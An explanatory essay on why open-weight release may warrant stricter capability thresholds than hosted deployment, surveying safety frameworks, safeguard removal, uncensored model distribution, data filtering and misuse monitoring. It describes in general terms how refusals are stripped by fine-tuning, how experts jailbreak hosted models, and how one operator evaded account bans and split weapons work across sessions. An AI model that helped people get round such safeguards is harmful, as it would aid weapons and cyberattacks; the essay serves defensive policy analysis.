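# Why thresholds for open release should differ from thresholds for hosted deployment

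## Open weights, hosted deployment and what a capability threshold decides

AI companies usually either keep a model on their own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface, or publish it for anyone to download. Before either kind of release, many companies now test the model for dangerous abilities. They also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add protections or hold the model back. Researchers and developers disagree about whether the threshold should be lower for publishing a model than for hosting one.

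Suppose a developer has trained a model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. When someone with basic training in biology asks how to produce a known pathogen, the model explains the work and helps when an experiment fails, taking the person further than a search engine and textbooks would. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with using the other means available. The developer must now choose whether to host the model, publish its weights or do neither.

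Companies have already come close to this situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Hosting, publishing and the steps between

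A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Open-weight release means publishing the weights so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Hosted deployment means offering the model through an app or a programming interface (an API) while the weights stay on servers the developer controls.

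Newspapers and companies often call models with published weights "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta has done with its Llama models. The weights matter most for setting thresholds, because a person can misuse a model without seeing the data behind it. Publication is also irreversible, because a site such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights, can take a file down but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

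Bengio and colleagues list, in order, several steps between a model that nobody outside the company can use and one that everybody can download. A developer can offer the model only inside its own application. It can open an API so that other companies can build products on the model. It can let customers fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on examples they choose, while the developer still holds the weights. Finally, it can release the weights for download, with or without the code and data. People usually count every step before the download as closed.

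Two further arrangements depend on who gets access. With vetted access, the developer hosts the model and admits only users it has checked. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a model that finds and exploits security flaws to a small group of vetted customers in its programme for authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. With a gated download, the developer also checks applicants but then gives them the weights. If a vetted user turns out to be dishonest, the developer can close the account, but it can't take back weights that someone has downloaded and may pass on. A developer may also move through these arrangements in order, from outside testers to an API and then to the weights, which is called staged release.

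### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets thresholds for those capabilities and specifies the measures the developer must take before going further if a model crosses one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds.

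OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the sequence well. Staff first try to find the full ability that an attacker could draw out of the model, so they test a version that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best supporting software they have. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Automated tests come first, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies.

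The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, who compare them with two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, this means giving a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 would have. The model in the opening case therefore reaches High. A model reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. In biology, this means that it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help.

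At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys a model externally. At Critical, the duty begins during development. In 2025, the company committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

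Next, OpenAI's staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and collect evidence that the safeguard works. A safeguard may be a refusal trained into the model, a monitor that catches misuse as it happens, or a check on who gets an account. The staff then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Finally, the advisory group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes safer conditions. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

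The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, describes two thresholds in such a sequence. The first is a level of capability that could enable extreme harm if the developer took no further measures. The second is a test of whether the model is acceptable once those measures are in place. In the opening case, reaching the first threshold means only that the developer owes the public some safeguards, though most public argument about "the threshold" concerns this one. Whether the developer may then release the model depends on how well the safeguards work in the chosen form of release.

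OpenAI's procedures have changed since 2025. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The order of the steps is still recognisable, and the company still rates its models as High or Critical.

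### How much harm is acceptable, and how to measure it

Every capability threshold depends on a judgement about risk tolerance, the amount of expected harm that a decision-maker will accept. Older industries express their risk tolerance in numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

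Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept. The company would then build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use them to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability would become the threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it in day-to-day decisions because testers can measure what a model does far more easily than they can estimate how many people it might hurt.

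A capability threshold is a measurable but rough stand-in for a limit on risk, because the danger from a model also depends on how many people want to do harm with it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for tending to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster while neglecting how likely the disaster is. In their view, this can make thresholds too strict, for instance where malicious people have no access to the model. The same neglect can also make thresholds too lax. If a company sets a threshold for a hosted model and then publishes the weights of an equally capable one, it is relying on access restrictions that no longer apply.

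*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers still mostly use capability thresholds where other industries would use limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It also finds that they give less systematic attention to how people will get access to a model than to what the model can do.

This is why someone can argue for a lower threshold for open weights without being less tolerant of harm. A road authority lowers the speed limit in wet weather because cars take longer to stop, not because it has become less willing to accept accidents. Similarly, if a model of a given ability does more expected harm as a download than behind an API, a developer with one fixed limit on harm will reach that limit at a lower ability when it publishes the weights. The conclusion depends entirely on that condition, an empirical claim that could turn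 out to be false for some kinds of harm or model. Koessler and colleagues do not propose a separate threshold for open weights, but their method would yield one wherever the claim holds.

Some arguments about open models do concern how much risk to tolerate. Bengio and colleagues note that publishing weights helps poorly funded researchers and companies, and that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. An enthusiast for open models might accept more expected harm from a published model because it does more good, while a cautious official might accept less because no one can undo the release. Either view would move the threshold, but for a different reason than the argument about wet roads, and evidence about safeguards would do little to settle the disagreement.

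Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer has kept its risk tolerance fixed. OpenAI gives a figure for how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, but not for how probable such an outcome may be before the company holds a model back. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A reader therefore cannot tell whether two different capability levels would reflect the same risk tolerance or different ones.

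### Four meanings of a different threshold

People who call for a different threshold for open weights may mean any of four changes, each to a different step of the framework.

The most literal difference is **a lower capability level** for open release. The developer sets one level at which it stops publishing models and a higher one at which it stops hosting them, or hosts them only under heavy protection. A model that helps novices would be too dangerous to publish, and so might a weaker one that helps only people who already have expertise. Microsoft's risk scale, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, has a medium grade for models that give people with a doctorate in a related field some help with a known threat. A developer could stop publishing models at that grade and continue to host models above it.

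Others want the same threshold for both forms of release, but with safeguards that open release often cannot provide. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards either way, but a developer that has given the weights away can no longer watch how people use them or close an account. A developer can therefore host a High model once it has added protections, but very often cannot release the weights. OpenAI's rule that safeguards must come before external deployment has this effect unless the developer can build enough protection into the weights themselves.

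A third proposal is to keep the same capability threshold but **test a modified model**. People who download weights can train them further, so the developer does this first and compares the result with the threshold. OpenAI already says that its evaluations should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It also tests hosted models with their refusals almost entirely removed, so the main difference is that fine-tuning can reveal new skills an attacker could add by training.

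Finally, some people want **the same threshold with a stricter process** for open release. The developer might give outside auditors full access before it publishes the weights, or ask for stronger evidence that the model falls below the threshold. OpenAI treats the release of weights for an existing model as a change that can call for a new review, even if it approved the hosted version long ago. Open release needs extra care because the developer can't correct a mistake afterward as it could with a hosted model.

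The four changes lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose two models would be slightly below High as shipped by their developer. The first stays below High whatever anyone does to it, while the second reaches High after fine-tuning. The developer may host both. The table shows what it may publish if it adopts one change at a time, assuming both models exceed the lower level in the first row.

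| Change for open weights | Step it alters | Model that stays below High | Model that reaches High after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability level | Comparison with the threshold | Do not publish | Do not publish |
| Same level, with safeguards that open release cannot supply | Safeguards | Publish | Publish, if tests cover only the shipped version |
| Same level, tested on a modified model | Evaluation | Publish | Publish only with safeguards that survive further training |
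| Same level, with a stricter process | Decision | Publish after the extra review | Publish, unless the review uncovers the problem |

A developer can combine these changes, and OpenAI's 2025 framework includes elements of three of them. It requires safeguards before deployment, fine-tuning tests for open weights, and a reassessment when the company decides to publish. It does not set a lower capability threshold for open release than for hosted deployment. Someone who defends a single threshold for both may therefore accept the whole framework and still object strongly to a rule that would block the open release of the first of the two models.

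## Which safeguards end when weights are published

Most of the safeguards a developer adds when a model crosses a capability threshold run on the developer's servers, so they stop applying when people run the model elsewhere. The rest are part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, people recently used Anthropic's hosted Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running downloaded weights on their own computers, Anthropic would probably never have seen their requests. It would have had no accounts to ban, and its improved safeguards would not have reached their copies.

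| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but anyone can remove it by modifying them |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block harmful ones | The developer can publish them too, but users can leave them out |
| Usage monitoring | Staff and automated systems look for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on private copies |
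| Rate limits | Cap how much one account can ask for in a given time | Only the user's hardware limits use |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Reserve risky abilities for people the developer has vetted | Everyone gets the same abilities |
| Account bans | Cut off people whom the developer catches | There is no account to close |
| Patches | Reach every user once the developer updates its servers | Reach only people who choose to install the new version |
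| Withdrawal of the model | Ends access for everyone | Existing copies keep working |

After a developer publishes the weights, the safeguards on its own service stay in place, and many people will keep using that service. But anyone who wants to avoid those safeguards now has another way to use the same model.

How much protection a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights depends on how well its safeguards worked. In July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on cyberattack tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Publishing the weights therefore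 removed little protection against this kind of misuse, though Moonshot also gave up the chance to add effective protection later.

Whoever runs a published model can restore some of the missing controls. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to add their own input filters, output checks, access restrictions and rate limits. They warn that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A hospital that wants a reliable assistant has good reason to add these controls, but someone planning an attack has no reason to do so.

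Anyone with the weights can also easily bypass classifiers that a developer publishes with them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework still recommends publishing classifiers because they help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

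### Patches and recall

A developer may discover only after release that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested. If the developer hosts the model, it can add a classifier, restrict the dangerous ability to vetted users or shut the model down. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of a model the company can withdraw access to when a government considers it a security concern.

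Once weights are published, the developer can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. Tse and colleagues point out that the correction helps only where people adopt it. A company building a product on the model will usually want the fix, but an attacker will keep the old copy because it lacks the fix.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports both this argument and Nvidia's reply that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" and need managing wherever people deploy advanced AI. The reply does not address what a developer can do after discovering a problem, though Nvidia is right that people also misuse hosted models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft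 and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, but CBS News reports that they also acknowledged that these models carry "real and distinct risks".

### How cheaply people remove refusals

Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines certain requests, and further adjustments can undo it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, May 2026). The process can take as little as a few minutes.

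Larger models cost more to modify, but the sums are still small. *Guardrails Under Test* cites earlier work in which researchers spent less than $200 to cut an open model's refusal rate to about one percent. That model had 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. People have removed the refusals from large open models within days of release, and researchers have shown that it can also be done to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

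Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, asked 27 models for help with terrorist activities and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused 57 percent. Two models are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if removing safety training works.

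*Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse, though the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. A copy without refusals may therefore be less capable than the model the developer tested. Nobody knows how large this loss is for the newest models, so a developer cannot rely on it as a safeguard.

Copies of open models modified to remove refusals are common. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had modified with one popular technique for this, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. When CBS News reported on the subject later that year, a search on the site returned more than 8,000.

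Other counting methods give different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, although a few very popular models raise the average, and one person can download a file repeatedly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged versions. The security firm sorted the listings with a language model and did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so these figures are approximate.

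Many people have harmless reasons to use uncensored models. Security researchers, for example, need answers that an ordinary model may refuse to give. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes.

### One skilled person can supply many users

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a developer's. Publishing a model's weights gives all four groups access at once. If one professional team removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, ordinary users can run it without special skill.

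Once weights are published, only one capable person has to remove a safeguard, and others can then use the modified copy without repeating the work. It is therefore a mistake to judge a safeguard by how hard an average user would find it to remove. People also share tricks for getting past the safeguards on hosted models, but a developer that learns of a trick can try to block it for all users.

10a Labs traces how modified models spread. At least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face produced original uncensored models, and most left the distribution to others. A second group of accounts compressed the files into formats that run on ordinary computers, producing an average of 2.4 repackaged versions of each original. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged versions. The final step is often Ollama, a program that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43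 percent of the software projects mentioned it.

The number of projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025 as Ollama's collection of models matured, several months before a new tool sharply increased the supply of uncensored models. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. A developer that considers only how many people could remove its model's safeguards will therefore underestimate how many could use the model without them.

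### Safeguards meant to survive modification

People can easily remove refusals, so researchers have tried to build durable safeguards, which are protections in the weights meant to survive later changes to the model. Some are applied after a model has learned dangerous material. In unlearning, for example, the developer trains the finished model to suppress that knowledge.

These methods have mostly failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Tse and colleagues note that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, and that very little further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back. They also warn that common tests can make a safeguard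 look more durable than it is.

**Filtering the training data** has worked better than trying to make a model forget. The developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They searched the training text for terms connected with dangerous biology. In the stricter version, they removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

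The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. They did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, scoring no better than chance in one of the two question formats. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added after training.

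The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. That may not help an attacker much, since a person who can find the right document can also read it. But no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. The models were small by current standards, and the questions covered only harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Success on such questions doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

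O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Filtering is probably more promising for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a developer would struggle to remove the knowledge needed for hacking without also removing much of what makes a model good at programming.

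An attacker who wants to reverse a filter may have to spend much more on training material than on computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the attacks in the 2025 study would cost about $50 in rented computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable training material. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions and documents from a larger collection, which also covers other dangerous subjects and cost over $200,000 to create. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. That price would stop many individuals, but one well-funded group could pay it and publish the resulting model.

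Filtering training data offers little lasting protection when the missing material is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, but left performance on other proteins about the same. Further training on the missing sequences then almost fully restored the lost ability, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

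In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also working against unwanted knowledge throughout training. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

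For the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. The attacker needed about three times as much text for the smallest model and twenty times as much for the largest. If this trend continued, the method could become valuable for much larger models. But 2 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

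These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in the 2025 study. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions about a narrower subject. Because of this difference, no single number should be treated as the strength of a filter.

A developer might also keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network during training, then delete that part before publishing the weights. It could host the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one to everyone else. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale. Proposals to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware have also been demonstrated only at small scale, and not yet on a frontier model.

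### Hardware, licences and hosts

The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. An attacker needs expensive equipment to run such a model and even more to modify it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models are easier to use. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the listings it studied were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards.

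People who can't run a model because of its size can pay someone else to run it. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, an expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer the model. By August 2026, at least one outside company had done so. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on an outside service, which did not. *Guardrails Under Test* calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once someone with enough equipment offers the public a version stripped of its safeguards.

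An outside host can also monitor users, filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer could. But the developer no longer chooses the host or sets its rules. If one host enforces strict rules, a malicious user can look for another that doesn't, perhaps in a country where the authorities pay little attention.

Licences offer even less protection. A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence for its weights, and a legitimate company will usually comply to avoid being sued, but a person preparing a serious crime is unlikely to. The terms can also get lost as models spread. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload modified versions do not reliably carry over the original restrictions.

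Sites that distribute models could limit the supply of dangerous copies, but they have done so unevenly. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they identified as not suitable for all audiences. 10a Labs reports that one large distributor's profile later disappeared from the site along with its 936 repackaged models, but that copies remained available elsewhere. Because three accounts produced over half of the repackaged versions, acting against a few distributors could still reduce the supply more than acting against the many people who make the originals. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is already preparing in case sites such as Hugging Face take the modified models down.

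## How much protection hosted safeguards give

The case for a lower threshold for open weights depends on how well the safeguards on hosted models work.

A safeguard can fail because it doesn't cover a harmful request, or because someone gets around it. For example, a model might refuse to write malware for a user who announces a crime, but write it for a user who calls it a software test. Evaluators can find gaps in coverage by counting refusals, but they have to attack a safeguard to learn how well it resists a determined attacker.

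### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute work with companies that make commercial models and try to get past the models' safeguards, as an attacker would. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer many different requests that it should refuse.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. In both tests, an expert tried to get answers to requests related to biological misuse. The expert got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the newer model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring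 of conversations, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

The comparison covers only two models, and biological misuse is among the areas that companies defend most heavily. It also measures how long experts took, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. That is encouraging because many capability thresholds concern help for novices. But a novice could copy a jailbreak that an expert had published, at least until the company blocked it. The 7-hour figure also doesn't account for the chance that a company would notice a real attacker and close the account before the attack succeeded.

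Once the experts found a jailbreak, they could extract forbidden information about as accurately as from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But this measures whether the model complies, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the effort required varied greatly. Some recent models could be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could also be much easier to misuse outside biology, because a company may build a classifier for one kind of request and rely on the model's own refusals for others. Some models answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

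In these tests, testers broke the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on well-defended hosted models. But they broke the safeguards on poorly defended hosted models about as quickly as those on open ones. Keeping the weights on a server lets a company protect a model, but some companies had done little to protect theirs.

Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

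Even a company that invests heavily in safeguards can leave gaps in them. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use settings. In the company's own tests, the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A safeguard that works in a chat window may therefore work less well when the same model is using software.

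### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

Usage monitoring also protects hosted models, but laboratory attacks barely test it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such monitoring. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development.

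| What people used Claude for | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests |
| Several weeks of planning and analysis for bird flu research | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let the work through, and Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
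| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. It does not claim that the working scientists involved meant to cause harm. Research on how a virus spreads can help people make vaccines as well as weapons.

A blocked request can lead to a larger discovery. After the classifier stopped the grant application for the mosquito-borne virus in May 2026, Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told other AI companies and government authorities.

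The operator was back within days and, within a few weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists were still reaching Claude through services that stored no data. The operator had also set up the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Recovering from a ban took time and effort, but a determined group with technical skills could do it. The protection from Claude's refusals also depended on what other companies' models would answer.

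In the bird flu case, the safeguards limited the help the researcher got but did not end the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked this kind of research on more capable models. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited help, mostly with clerical parts of the analysis and planning. This is the company's own judgement, but it fits what it knows of the models, which cannot do biology research at an expert's level.

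The venom and toxin projects got past the classifier because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers were experts working on new compounds, which might become medicines or poisons. A classifier cannot reliably determine from a technical question which one a user wants. Anthropic therefore concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

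The disclosure cannot show how much misuse Anthropic missed. It also gives little indication of how common such work is, because the company chose notable cases. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The record on cyberattacks is less reassuring. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude at every stage of its operations, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. In another case, a criminal used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack others. Monitoring exposed these people only after they had done damage.

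Banning an account also does not undo the help its user has already received. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles, dividing the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

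Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have tighter protections. This is mildly encouraging, but the public cannot use Mythos, so limited access may explain its clean record as much as the other safeguards do.

### A hosted model that refused nothing

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it through Z.ai's own hosted API on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking tests on it.

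SaferAI used the API, so its result applies to the hosted service as well as the weights. On these tasks, Z.ai had no effective safeguard to block answers, and a user of the service met no more resistance than someone who had downloaded the model would expect. Z.ai may still monitor accounts and ban people afterwards, which a test of refusals would not detect.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, used a different method and got a more mixed result. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so they measured only the protection built into the model. They first gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as building a tool for a cyberattack. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when staff added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

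The testers then asked the model to turn known software flaws into working attacks in 10 tasks, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It never refused. GLM-5.2 had learned to reject openly criminal requests, but an attacker can leave out the criminal purpose. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. For these comparisons, the American models ran with their developers' classifiers switched on, as they do for the public.

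Z.ai's safeguards do better in some rankings. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives the company's models 59.3 for safety in September 2026, above Google at 50.9 but below OpenAI at 67.5 and Anthropic at 73.5. Mistral comes last of nine developers with 17.9. The scores cover manipulation and loss of human control as well as protection against weapons and hacking. Some of the tests consist of plainly harmful requests, the kind that GLM-5.2 refused for CAISI. A good average on such tests is compatible with SaferAI's result and would not justify hosting a model that helps anyone who words a request carefully.

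Z.ai changed its approach with the next version, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An assessment of a host's safeguards can therefore go out of date within a few months.

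### Hosting models above a threshold

Developers already rely on safeguards to justify hosting models they would otherwise hold back. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a precaution, because it could no longer be confident enough from its tests that the model did not need these protections.

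Anthropic has since split one model into two versions. Fable 5 is available to the public, with classifiers that block a wide range of biological research questions, including many that legitimate scientists ask. Mythos 5 is available only to users Anthropic has approved. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its newest ones. It therefore relies on classifiers to make Fable 5 acceptable for public use, and on vetting users for Mythos 5.

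OpenAI did something similar at a higher level of its own scale when it began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers in September 2026, after rating the model Critical in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would restrict the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for cybersecurity.

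CAISI measured the American models' hacking ability with their outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, earned 57 percent of the available points for turning known flaws into attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent. GLM-5.2, an open model, earned 21 percent. Someone who gets past a leading hosted model's safeguards may therefore gain far more hacking ability than an open model would give them.

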